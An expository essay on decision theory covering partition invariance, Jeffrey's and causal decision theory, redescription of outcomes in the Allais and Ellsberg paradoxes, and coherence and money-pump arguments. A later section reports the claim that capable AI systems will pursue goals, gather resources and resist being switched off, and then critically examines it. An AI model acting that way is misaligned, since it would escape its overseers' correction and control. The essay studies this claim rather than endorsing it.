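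Gustafsson concludes that the objection to the Laplace rule would also count against every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities, because they all depend on how the states are divided. Counting outcomes instead of states does not help, because acts a and c can each lead to 2 or 1, so both would score 1.5, although c is better. Gustafsson also considers distinguishing two states whenever some possible act would have different outcomes in them, but expects this to produce an enormous number of states.

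The proof treats the first state as neither more nor less probable than the whole of the second state, and later than half of it. An agent with definite probabilities cannot do both. If it gives the first state a probability of ½ and each half of the second ¼, then a and b have an expected utility of 1.5 and c has 1.75, so it prefers c and the contradiction disappears. Gustafsson's result is therefore a problem for agents without probabilities. Expected utility handles duplicate states, but it has a different weakness when the states depend on what the agent does.

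### When states depend on the act

Jeffrey's book *The Logic of Decision* begins with an argument for nuclear disarmament, which *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) recounts. Either there will be a war or there will not. If there is, it will be less terrible without nuclear weapons, and if there isn't, the country will be better off without them. Disarming therefore seems right whatever happens. With some illustrative utilities:

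| Act | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| Keep weapons | −100 | 0 |
| Disarm | −50 | 50 |

Disarming is better by 50 in both columns. But suppose that nuclear weapons deter attack, so that the probability of war is 0.1 if the country keeps them and 0.8 if it disarms. Keeping them is then worth 0.1 × (−100) + 0.9 × 0 = −10, and disarming is worth 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. Jeffrey pointed out that the original argument needs an extra premise, that the probability of war is the same whether or not the country disarms. Supporters of disarmament could try to defend the premise by arguing that nuclear weapons make accidental war more likely and that this cancels out the deterrent effect.

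The apparent dominance also depends on the choice of columns. We could follow Savage and use states that describe how war depends on the weapons, such as "there will be war only if we disarm". In that state, keeping the weapons leads to an armed peace, worth 0, and disarming leads to a war, worth −50. Disarming is no longer better in every column, so the country has to consider how likely this state is.

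### The same value for every partition

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied a representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. In this theory, acts, states and outcomes are all propositions, such as "we disarm" or "there is a war". They belong to one algebra, a collection that also contains every proposition formed from its members with "and", "or" and "not". An act is a proposition the agent can make true if it wants to. Every proposition has a probability P and a value V, which measures how welcome it would be to learn that the proposition is true.

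To evaluate an act A, the agent chooses a partition, a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and calculates

V(A) = Σ P(S|A) · V(A and S),

where the sum runs over the propositions S in the partition and P(S|A) is the probability of S given that the agent does A.

To see why every partition gives the same answer, suppose first that there are finitely many fully detailed possibilities, or worlds, w. The value of a proposition is the average value of the worlds in which it is true, weighted by their probabilities given that proposition:

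V(A) = Σ P(w|A) · V(w).

Grouping the worlds by any partition leaves V(A) unchanged. For each group S, the value of "A and S" is the average over the worlds in S, weighting each world by P(w | A and S). The formula multiplies this average by P(S|A). Since P(S|A) × P(w | A and S) = P(w|A), each world keeps its original weight, and adding up the groups gives V(A) again. Bolker's theory has no smallest propositions to serve as worlds, but its values follow the same averaging rule.

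Suppose that after disarming, the country's main ally may stay or leave:

| If the country disarms | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| War, ally stays | 0.3 | −20 |
| War, ally leaves | 0.5 | −68 |
| Peace, ally stays | 0.1 | 60 |
| Peace, ally leaves | 0.1 | 40 |

The four rows add up to −6 − 34 + 6 + 4 = −30. If the agent divides the possibilities into war and peace, the averages within the two groups are −50 and 50, and the total is 0.8 × (−50) + 0.2 × 50 = −30. If it divides them by what the ally does, the averages are 0 and −50, and the total is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × (−50) = −30.

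*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, notes that the agent can even use the outcomes themselves as the partition. This is convenient when the agent must choose between £10 and a coin toss, and nobody will toss the coin if the agent takes the £10. The states for that decision are hard to specify, but the possible outcomes of each option are easy to list.

Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that every adequate theory must be partition invariant in this way, because people only ever face small-world decisions. Applied in a small world, Savage's formula undervalues Jones's ticket, which gives him a car if the summer is dry and cash if it is wet, because it uses the car's average value of 6. Jeffrey's formula instead uses the value of "Jones has the ticket and gets the car", which is 10, so the ticket scores ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7, as it does in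 the grand world.

A small example shows why preferences do not fix a unique probability function in Jeffrey's theory. Take two equally probable propositions, exactly one of which is true, with values of 1 and −1. If their probabilities were instead ¾ and ¼ and their values 1 and −3, the average would still be 0. Bolker showed how to make such a change throughout the algebra without altering any preference. On a scale where a proposition that is certain to be true has the value 0, the new functions are

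P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + cV(X)) and V′(X) = V(X) · (1 + c) ÷ (1 + cV(X)),

with c = ½ in this example. Any number c will do if it keeps 1 + cV(X) safely above zero for every proposition. Only an agent whose values have no upper or lower limit escapes the problem.

Joyce's solution is to start from two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what it considers more probable, which together can determine a single probability function. Mongin and Baccelli (2020), in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*, object that this abandons the main tradition in decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce accepts this, and argues that Savage gets a unique probability function only through implausible assumptions such as constant acts. His reply is reasonable, given that Jones's choices in the earlier case fit two different views of the weather.

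### Partitions in causal decision theory

P(S|A) measures how strongly an act indicates a state, and an act can indicate a state without causing it. In Newcomb's problem, the standard example, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a clear one containing $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty.

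If the predictor is right 95 per cent of the time and utility is proportional to money, Jeffrey's formula gives an expected payoff of $950,000 for taking only the closed box and $51,000 for taking both. Causal decision theorists reply that the contents of the closed box are already fixed, so taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more.

David Lewis captured this reasoning with the formula

U(A) = Σ P(K) · V(A and K),

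in which the probability of K does not depend on the act. Used with just any partition, the formula can give the wrong advice. Suppose each prediction has a probability of ½. If the states are the two predictions, one box scores 500,000 and both boxes score 501,000. But "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" also form a partition, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Using these states, the same formula gives 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both, which reverses the recommendation. The error arises because the agent's choice affects whether a fixed prediction turns out to be right.

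The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives a more extreme case from Lewis. If all the worlds in each state are equally good, every act gets the same score, because an act can affect value only by changing which state obtains, and the score leaves out that effect.

Lewis therefore allowed only partitions into dependency hypotheses. Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that, in Lewis's account, each dependency hypothesis specifies, for every available act, what the chances of the relevant results would be if the agent performed it. In Newcomb's problem, one hypothesis is that the agent would get $1,000,000 by taking one box and $1,001,000 by taking both. The other is that it would get nothing by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both. This works well when two such short descriptions cover the whole problem. In everyday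 decisions, full dependency hypotheses need the detail of the grand world, so Joyce objects that Lewis's theory does not apply to small worlds.

Joyce instead changes the probabilities. For each act A, the agent imagines performing it and moves the probability of every world in which it does something else to the nearest worlds in which it does A. This is called imaging, and the resulting probabilities, written Pᴬ, replace P(·|A) in Jeffrey's formula:

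U(A) = Σ Pᴬ(S) · U(A and S),

where U(A and S) is an average over the worlds in S, weighted by the same imaged probabilities. The proof for Jeffrey's formula then applies unchanged, so any partition will do. In Newcomb's problem, imagining a different choice leaves the prediction as it was. If each prediction has a probability of ½, the prediction has a probability of ½ of being right under either act. One box scores ½ × 1,000,000 = 500,000, and both boxes score ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 1,001,000 = 501,000, which agrees with the first calculation.

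Joyce's formula frees the agent from having to use one particular table, but it doesn't make the causal question any easier. The agent now needs causal knowledge to decide which worlds are nearest instead of which states to put in the table. Gallow proves that Joyce's and Lewis's formulas give the same values if the imaged probabilities match the chances that would result from each act and the agent has no special evidence about the future.

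In *Interventionist decision theory*, Stern keeps Lewis's formula but uses causal models of the few variables in the agent's problem as the dependency hypotheses. As Gallow notes, an intervention on the agent's choice in such a model changes only the variables that the choice influences, so in Newcomb's problem it does not change the prediction. Stern objects that other interventionist theories, which use conditional probabilities, let an agent's choice depend on correlations with things the agent cannot affect. Stern's agent can work with a short list of variables, but the quality of the advice depends on that list. If the list omits something that the agent cares about and its choice affects, the agent cannot detect the omission from the model.

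### Agents that are part of what they model

Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein make a different case for Jeffrey's theory. They hold that a theory for an agent that is part of the world it describes should meet two conditions. The first, austerity, is that the agent need not rank things it considers impossible, and their complaint about Savage rests on this condition. The second, richness, is that the agent can form beliefs about everything it can consider, including itself. Savage's theory assigns probabilities only to states, so the agent can't assign one to "I will take the bet". It can in Jeffrey's theory, which treats that statement as a proposition like any other.

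Herrmann and colleagues distinguish the Jeffrey–Bolker framework from the rule for choosing within it. Someone who accepts the framework can still follow either evidential or causal decision theory.

Being able to represent its own acts helps an agent that makes a series of decisions. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, observes that a choice is first a possible consequence of earlier choices, then an act, and finally part of the state of the world in which the agent makes later choices. Jeffrey's agent can represent the choice as the same proposition throughout and update its probability. But Skyrms adds that the agent must still work out which propositions it can make true, and this requires a causal judgement that the algebra does not supply.

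One commenter replied to Herrmann and colleagues that Savage's theory can also be rich if one stretches the meanings of "state", "act" and "consequence". Mongin and Baccelli, by contrast, complain that Jeffrey's theory blurs the distinctions between the three instead of solving the problems they raise. They also object that every proposition in Bolker's algebra except the contradiction must have positive probability. Zero-probability possibilities matter in game theory because players need to consider moves they are sure nobody will make.

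This restriction causes a problem for an agent with beliefs about its own behaviour. As the agent decides, its probability for the act it will choose approaches 1 and its probabilities for the other acts approach 0. Skyrms points out that once these reach 0, probabilities conditional on the rejected acts are undefined. The agent can then no longer calculate the expected value of those acts. Causal decision theory avoids this problem because an agent can imagine performing an act that it is sure it will not perform, but some forms of austerity would rule out imagining such an act.

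On balance, Jeffrey's framework seems better suited to agents that reason about themselves, at least while they are undecided. But it requires more than the word "austerity" suggests. Although it excludes impossible propositions, each proposition it includes divides into finer ones without end, and the agent must have preferences about all of them.

### Distinctions the agent has never drawn

Checking for partition invariance can show that one of an agent's values is mistaken, but not which one. Karni's cook valued a plain five-egg omelette at 4, although the two finer outcomes it combines, worth 2 and 4, had a probability-weighted average of only 2.4. Jeffrey's formula requires the two figures to be equal. The cook could make them equal by lowering the value of the plain omelette to 2.4, on the grounds that wasting a good egg is bad even if nobody finds out, or by raising the 2 to 4, on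 the grounds that unseen waste does no harm.

The formula gives even less help if the agent has never drawn the distinction. Suppose the country valued a war after disarmament at −50 without ever considering its ally. It now realises that the ally might stay or leave, and judges that if war follows disarmament, the ally would stay with a probability of 0.375. If the −50 is to stand, the two new values x and y must satisfy

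0.375x + 0.625y = −50.

The values in the earlier table, −20 and −68, satisfy this equation. So do −50 and −50, which would mean the ally makes no difference, and −100 and −20, which would mean the country is better off without it. The country may also decide that −50 was a poor estimate, and then the equation no longer applies. Bolker's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes the agent's preferences already extend to every proposition in the algebra. Theories of awareness growth need further principles to say how an agent should value new propositions.

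## Redescribing outcomes so that choices satisfy the axioms

Jones's bets looked inconsistent when "car" counted as a single outcome, but they made sense once the table separated a car in a dry summer from a car in a wet one. Defenders of expected utility have redescribed outcomes in the same way to answer the most famous counterexamples, in which people break the axioms for what seem to be good reasons. This almost always works. But if every pattern of choice satisfies the axioms under some description, then an agent meets no standard by satisfying them, and knowing that it satisfies them does not help predict what it will do next.

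### A polite choice of cake

The economist Amartya Sen imagined a person who helps herself to cake before someone else does. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. No utility function over slices fits both choices, because the first requires the medium slice to have higher utility than the small one and the second requires the opposite. The choices violate the contraction property, which requires someone who picks an option from a menu to pick it from any shorter menu that includes it.

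Her reason is that it is rude to take the largest slice. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss two ways of including this in the descriptions of the outcomes. One is to add what she leaves for the other person. Taking the small slice then becomes "small for her, medium for the other" on the short menu and "small for her, medium or large for the other" on the long one. No option now appears on both menus, so the contraction property holds vacuously.

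The other way is to label slices by rank, so that she takes "second-largest" both times. Baccelli and Mongin count the property as vacuous here too, but that seems to be a mistake. Both labels on the short menu, "second-largest" and "largest", are also on the long one, so the property applies and she satisfies it. With rank labels, we can also predict that she will take the second-largest of four slices. This requires treating a small slice on one menu and a medium slice on the other as the same outcome, which suits only someone who doesn't care about size for its own sake.

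In another of Sen's examples, a woman prefers accepting an acquaintance's invitation to tea over staying at home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home, because the longer menu changes what she believes about the house. The economist Walter Bossert represented "going for tea" as a set of two possible outcomes, tea in a house with cocaine and tea in a house without it. The offer of cocaine eliminates the second. She can then have one consistent ranking, but the option she first accepted is not on the longer menu, so the contraction property again holds vacuously.

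### The Allais paradox

Maurice Allais presented his counterexample in 1952. It is easiest to follow as a draw of one ball from an urn of 100 numbered balls, with prizes in millions of French francs.

| Act | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais held that a very prudent person could reasonably choose p₁ over q₁, and then q₂ over p₂. In the first choice, p₁ guarantees a fortune, and even a 1 per cent chance of ending up with nothing seems too much to risk. In the second, the agent will probably get nothing either way, so it may as well try for the larger prize. If the agent maximises expected utility, these two choices require

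- u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.89 · u(100) + 0.01 · u(0)
- 0.10 · u(500) + 0.90 · u(0) > 0.11 · u(100) + 0.89 · u(0)

Subtracting 0.89 · u(100) from both sides of the first line leaves 0.11 · u(100) > 0.10 · u(500) + 0.01 · u(0). Subtracting 0.89 · u(0) from both sides of the second leaves the reverse inequality, so no utility function satisfies both. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, because p₁ and q₁ differ only on balls 1 to 11, where p₁ matches p₂ and q₁ matches q₂.

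Many economists later treated the paradox as an experimental finding about how people behave. Mongin argues in *The Allais paradox*, using the records of a 1952 conference in Paris, that Allais meant it as an argument about the "rational man" and not the "real man". Read that way, the paradox is harder to dismiss as a common error. Allais used lotteries instead of an urn. Lotteries attach probabilities directly to prizes without mentioning states. The paradox therefore threatens the independence axiom, which belongs to the version of expected utility theory that began with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion should not change which of the two the agent prefers.

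The violation can be shown using a lottery l that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. q₁ is an 11 per cent chance of l and an 89 per cent chance of 100, while p₁ is an 11 per cent chance of 100 and an 89 per cent chance of 100. By independence, choosing p₁ implies preferring 100 to l. In the other pair, the 89 per cent chance is of nothing, and choosing q₂ implies preferring l to 100. Philosophers usually discuss the paradox with the urn, but Baccelli and Mongin point out that independence and the sure-thing principle are mathematically distinct, so a defence of one need not protect the other.

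The standard defence redescribes the outcomes for ball 11. Someone who chose q₁ and draws that ball has given up a certain fortune and will bitterly regret it, whereas someone who chose q₂ would probably have won nothing anyway. The defender therefore writes "0 with regret" in the q₁ row and "0 without regret" in the q₂ row. Now q₁ and q₂ differ on ball 11, so the two choices no longer have the structure that the sure-thing principle covers, and the principle holds vacuously.

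Expected utility can then fit both choices. Suppose u(0) = 0, u(100) = 10 and u(500) = 12. Without the new label, p₁ has an expected utility of 10 and q₁ has 0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 = 10.1, while p₂ has 1.1 and q₂ has 1.2, so the agent should choose q both times. If "0 with regret" has a utility of −20, the expected utility of q₁ falls to 9.9 and the agent chooses p₁ and q₂, as Allais wanted. Any value below −10 would also work, which means the regret must lower utility by more than the loss of 100 million francs does.

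### Limits on new distinctions

The decision analyst Howard Raiffa described this defence in 1968 without endorsing it. Baccelli and Mongin quote his complaint that, with this flexibility, "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky stated the worry more generally in 1975. If nothing constrains how we interpret outcomes, we can always interpret them so that the axioms hold, and the theory becomes "empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints", because no choice could disprove it as a description of behaviour or count as a mistake.

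Philosophers have responded with principles of individuation, rules about when two outcomes count as different. The philosopher Lara Buchak sorted them into three groups:

- **By justifiers.** John Broome would separate two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- **By actual preferences.** On a principle that Buchak draws from James Dreier, we should separate them if and only if the agent does prefer one to the other.
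- **By properties.** On a principle that she draws from Philip Pettit, we should separate them if and only if they differ in some property that the agent desires or wants to avoid.

Broome's rule would allow "0 with regret" if regret is a reasonable thing to want to avoid, but would not allow "0 on a Tuesday" for someone with no reason to care about the day. Broome used this to argue against moderate Humeanism, the view that reason requires preferences to be consistent but does not constrain what anyone should want. If reason permits people to distinguish any two outcomes, consistency rules nothing out. The axioms therefore constrain preferences only if reason sometimes requires indifference, which is already a requirement on what people want. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory (2017)* replies that standard decision theory assumes the description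 of the problem already includes everything relevant to the agent, so judging whether that description is legitimate is not part of the theory. This defends the Humean but concedes Broome's main point, that the axioms alone cannot show that anyone is irrational.

In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier objected that an outsider can invent a good reason for choices the agent made for no such reason. Suppose Sen's diner took the smaller slice because she had miscounted the plates. Politeness would justify her choices, but it did not guide them, and she may really have been inconsistent. Dreier proposed asking her why she chose as she did. Baccelli and Mongin think this works for the cake example but not for Allais's lotteries, where an agent may say it wanted to avoid regret without having a view on whether the zero in one row is the same outcome as the zero in another.

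We can't learn how an agent ranks "0 with regret" against "0 without regret" by watching it choose, so we would have to ask it. Nobody can offer it a choice between the two, because the regret comes from having turned down something else. Yet Savage's theory requires a constant act that yields "0 with regret" even when there was nothing to regret, which is as odd as an act that yields a six-egg omelette even when one of the eggs is rotten.

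Baccelli and Mongin prefer the rule based on actual preferences, and would fall back on justifiers when evidence about the agent is missing but its reasons are obvious, as in the tea example. They doubt that the rule about properties is separate, because desired properties are just the agent's reasons for its preferences. They also think the redescriptions have more serious faults that this debate does not address.

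### Regret and disappointment in full

The regret label is incomplete. An agent that chooses p₁ and draws one of balls 1 to 10 has missed 500 million, and should presumably regret that too. Once we add regret wherever it belongs, the recommendation depends on how the regrets balance out. The defence is also logically trivial, because it only stops the sure-thing principle from applying. Baccelli and Mongin want a defence in which the principle and the agent's first choice together imply the second, so that the counterexample becomes evidence for the principle. Finally, the defence is insular, since those who attach the labels seldom check whether economists' detailed theories of regret and disappointment support them.

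Baccelli and Mongin run this check with minimax regret. With the utilities above, p₁ can fall short of q₁ by 2, on balls 1 to 10, and q₁ can fall short of p₁ by 10, on ball 11, so the agent chooses p₁. The shortfalls between p₂ and q₂ are the same, so the agent also chooses p₂, and the paradox disappears. The rule compares acts within each state and ignores states where they match, so it satisfies the sure-thing principle. More refined state-by-state theories of regret have the same result, and none distinguishes a zero with regret from a zero without it in the way the defence requires.

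Disappointment compares what the agent got with what the same act might have given it in other states. In a theory due to the decision analyst David Bell, the agent subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between the prize and the act's average payout. The average payout is 139 million for q₁ and 50 million for q₂, so getting zero is more disappointing after q₁. Baccelli and Mongin say that a cautious agent, one that follows maximin, will therefore make Allais's choices. This doesn't follow, because the average payout of p₂ is only 11 million. Getting zero is therefore less disappointing after p₂ than after q₂, and the cautious agent chooses p₂. An agent that ranks acts by their average score can make Allais's choices. If the penalty is 20 units for a gap of 139 million and almost nothing for gaps of 50 million or less, the scores are the same as in the regret example, with 9.9 for q₁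 against 10 for p₁, and 1.2 for q₂ against 1.1 for p₂.

Their main conclusion, that redescription fails for Allais, still holds after the correction. If outcomes are sums of money, the theory of disappointment has to violate the sure-thing principle to reproduce the paradox, and the theories of regret satisfy the principle but then can't reproduce the paradox. They are more favourable to redescription in the cake example. Bossert and his fellow economist Kotaro Suzumura have a general theory of choice under social norms, in which the agent chooses from the options that the norm allows. Politeness fits this theory easily, though the contraction property still holds only vacuously, because the medium slice is forbidden when it is the largest.

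### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 counterexample concerns unknown probabilities. An urn holds one red ball and two others, each either black or yellow. Each bet pays $100 if the ball drawn has one of the listed colours.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| g₁ | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| f₂ | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| g₂ | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Ellsberg preferred a bet on red (f₁) to a bet on black (g₁), and a bet on black or yellow (g₂) to a bet on red or yellow (f₂), because f₁ and g₂ have known chances of winning, one third and two thirds. The first preference suggests that he thought red more probable than black, and the second suggests the opposite, since both of its bets win on yellow. The two pairs of bets differ only in what they pay on yellow, so the preferences also violate the sure-thing principle.

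Redescribing the states helps here. Suppose the balls are numbered, with ball 1 always red, and a state specifies both the number drawn and the colours of balls 2 and 3. This separates uncertainty about what is in the urn from uncertainty about which ball is drawn, which the original table combines. Economists have developed a rule for such cases called second-order expected utility. The agent calculates an ordinary expected utility for each possible urn, applies a curved function to each result, and then averages over the urns.

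As an illustration, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, let the curved function be the square root, and let the four possible colourings be equally likely:

| Bet | Both black | One of each (two ways) | Both yellow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| g₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0.49 |
| f₂ | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.80 |
| g₂ | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.82 |

The agent prefers f₁ to g₁ and g₂ to f₂. The square root makes a poor urn lower a bet's value more than a good urn raises it, so the agent favours bets whose chances don't depend on the urn. This time the choices follow from the theory, and the sure-thing principle holds in a substantial way within each of the two kinds of uncertainty. It fails for the two together, so second-order expected utility departs modestly from Savage's theory rather than defending it. Mongin and Baccelli rejected the philosopher Richard Bradley's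 way of redefining Ellsberg's problem, but a year later, in 2021, they judged that redescription comes close to succeeding here, provided that it covers the states as well as the outcomes and that the defender is willing to revise the axioms too.

### Utility for whatever the agent cares about

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this debate's premise that a sum of money or a slice of cake is the natural outcome and anything more detailed is a redescription. He thinks economists and philosophers are using the same words for different projects. Economists want a theory of consumers that yields laws of supply and demand, and defining utility over goods helps with that. Philosophers want a general account of how to act on one's beliefs in pursuit of one's goals, whatever they are. People care about fairness, safety and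 good manners, so a utility function that represents everything they care about must take these into account.

On this view, detailed outcomes are not ad hoc. A theorist can take an outcome to be a complete world, meaning everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act. Alternatively, the theorist can follow David Lewis and make outcomes just detailed enough to settle how good things are by the agent's own standards. Schwarz accepts that any behaviour then fits the theory, since someone's only goal might be to behave in exactly that way.

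He also opposes Broome's restriction and a similar one from Gustafsson, who would treat two outcomes as the same if and only if reason requires indifference between them. Someone might prefer one of two such outcomes anyway and pay to get it. Under these rules the utility function cannot represent her preference, so she counts as failing to maximise expected utility. But she is pursuing what she wants quite effectively, so the fault, if there is one, lies in her desire.

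Schwarz seems to be right about what utility should cover. The figures for Allais's urn fit an agent that hates disappointment, and it would be odd to call that agent irrational because the table listed only francs. But on his view, we can no longer use the axioms to identify bad choices unless we already know what the agent cares about, and Tversky wanted to protect that use. Although this loss matters little to a philosopher who wants a general account of means and ends, it is serious for anyone who hopes to predict a machine's behaviour from the axioms alone.

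### A utility function for every policy

Some writers on AI argue that an agent that violates the axioms will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. This argument goes back to papers by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2007 and 2008. The writers expect capable AI systems to avoid being exploited in this way, and so to act as if they maximised expected utility. Many of them infer from this that such systems will pursue goals, gather resources and resist being switched off.

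The AI researcher Rohin Shah challenged the inference in 2018 with a construction that pushes redescription to its limit. Let a history h be the complete record of everything an agent observes and does, and let a policy π specify one action for every point that a history could reach. For any policy at all, define

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π specifies at that point, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

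An agent that follows the policy π gets a utility of 1 however the world responds. Any policy with some chance of departing from π has a lower expected utility. So π maximises expected utility, whether the agent is a brilliant strategist, a robot that only twitches, or a program that answers every question with the letter A. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces Shah's argument to two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is directed at a goal. It follows that maximising a utility function does not make an agent goal-directed.

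The construction is useless for prediction, because nobody can write down U without first knowing everything the policy would do. It also undermines the idea of exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, considers an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have circular preferences and to have lost three pence for nothing, but it may instead value a banana at the first step, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. In that case it bought what it wanted each time, and the trader did not exploit it.

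The argument therefore needs outcomes coarse enough that having the apple at the end counts as the same outcome as having it at the start. If outcomes include the whole history, no agent is exploitable, and every agent already maximises expected utility.

### Money pumps

Even if we fix the outcomes, so that an apple always counts as the same outcome, it is still unclear that avoiding exploitation would make an agent maximise expected utility. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom by describing a series of trades that would harm an agent that violated it. The simplest series is like the fruit trades, and an agent that foresees it can avoid the harm by refusing one of the trades, but other series harm even an agent that plans ahead.

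Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and holds A. It can pay a small fee now to keep A and end the trading, and it still prefers A minus the fee to B. If it refuses, it can take B and stop. If it refuses again, it must choose between C and A. It knows that it would choose C at the last step, so it would take B at the second. The first choice is therefore between A minus the fee and B, so the agent pays the fee to keep A, which it already had.

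Gustafsson relies on four axioms for preferences between lotteries: independence, transitivity, completeness and continuity. Transitivity rules out circular preferences. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers B to a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is low enough, and prefers the gamble when that chance is high enough. *Money-Pump Arguments* claims to give compelling arguments for the first three axioms, but only something close to one for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of C, and the same penny to avoid a one in a billion chance. This may be foolish, but Bales notes that it is not a guaranteed loss.

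Completeness is harder to defend than it looks. *There are no coherence theorems*, published in 2023 by the philosopher Elliott Thornley under the name EJT, reviews the theorems that writers on AI had cited. Those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey connect axioms to expected utility but are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments, which concern sets of bets that are certain to lose money, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Thornley adds that money pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how the agent will behave.

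Thornley's example is someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If it doesn't, she has what he calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete. She might swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, ending up a dollar short. But her preferences don't require her to make both swaps, and she can protect herself by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Under this rule, she keeps the album once she has given up the egg and the dollar for it. Thornley proves that an agent can follow the rule without ever acting against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

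The gap also threatens the defence of transitivity. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if rational preferences may be incomplete. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* disputes Thornley's conclusion and asks for a stronger case against completeness and against other possible routes to the same result. Bales suspects that the argument for completeness works if the aim is only to model an AI system's behaviour, not to describe how it decides, but he does not develop this idea.

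Shah's construction of a utility function for every agent is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with incomplete preferences cannot have one, because the two concern different outcomes. Thornley's agent has no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars. Her rule makes her turn down the egg if she has already refused the egg and a dollar, though she might accept it on another day. An observer could represent this by treating "the egg, after refusing the egg and a dollar" as a separate outcome, just as "0 with regret" can be treated as a separate outcome from "0".

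Bales also questions whether capable systems would make themselves wholly immune to exploitation. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Immunity is useful only if somebody is able and willing to set up the harmful trades, and such a person could often gain more by lying or making threats. Immunity also takes computing power and development effort that could go elsewhere. Bales concludes that the pressure to avoid exploitation will push AI systems towards maximising expected utility, mostly in the situations they are likely to meet, but may not bring them very close to it.

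Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that a similar pressure exists. She holds that an agent's actual preferences limit which utility functions can describe it, so consistency constrains what it does. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but argues that he overlooks a connection between coherence and goals. Both replies are plausible for an agent that already cares about results in the world, but neither would show that the twitching robot must come to care about them.

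### Restrictions that would allow predictions

The simplest restriction is that utility depends only on the final state, such as what the agent owns, and increases with money. No such utility function fits an agent that makes the three fruit trades knowing they are coming, since refusing them all would leave it with the same apple and three more pence. The restriction therefore gives the theory content, because the theory could now be wrong about an agent. But utility also can't differ between two histories that end with the same holdings, even if only one includes a lie. This rules out Sen's polite diner, who cares what else was on the plate, and any agent that wants to keep its promises or avoid getting rich by fraud.

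A looser restriction would allow any label that applies to many decisions and has the same utility in all of them. "Second-largest slice" passes because it covers menus that nobody has tried yet. Bell's disappointment penalty also passes, since someone could estimate it from one set of gambles and test it on another. "0 with regret" fails if the defender writes it into a single cell and has no rule for where else it belongs. Shah's utility function fails most clearly, because each label is a complete history, which no agent goes through twice. This test differs from Baccelli and Mongin's because a redescription could make an axiom hold vacuously in one example and still yield predictions about others.

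Bales suggests limiting attention to fairly simple utility functions, because they are easier to compute and successful agents may tend towards simplicity. A preference for more money over less takes one line to state, whereas Shah's function is as long as the policy it describes. Bales also suggests studying present training methods for clues about what future systems will value, assuming those systems descend from present ones.

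Training could affect whether an agent's choices look coherent when outcomes are described only by end results. If developers score an agent only on its results at the end of a task, circular trades lower its score, and training will tend to remove them whatever the agent might have valued along the way. If they score its behavior at each step, such as whether it asks permission before spending money, it may repeatedly give up profitable trades. Someone who recorded only its final balance would call that incoherent, even though the agent did what its training rewarded.

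## Experiments on framing in people and language models

Experimenters describe the same options in two ways before an agent chooses and compare the answers, whereas theorists redescribe outcomes after an agent has chosen, to see whether its choices fit the axioms. A difference between the answers is usually called a framing effect, but it may be due to chance, since answers vary even when the question stays the same, or to information that only one description includes. The agent's preference depends on the wording itself, contrary to description invariance, only if neither of these explains the difference.

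### The disease problem

In the best-known experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked groups of students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. Each group saw one version of the choice.

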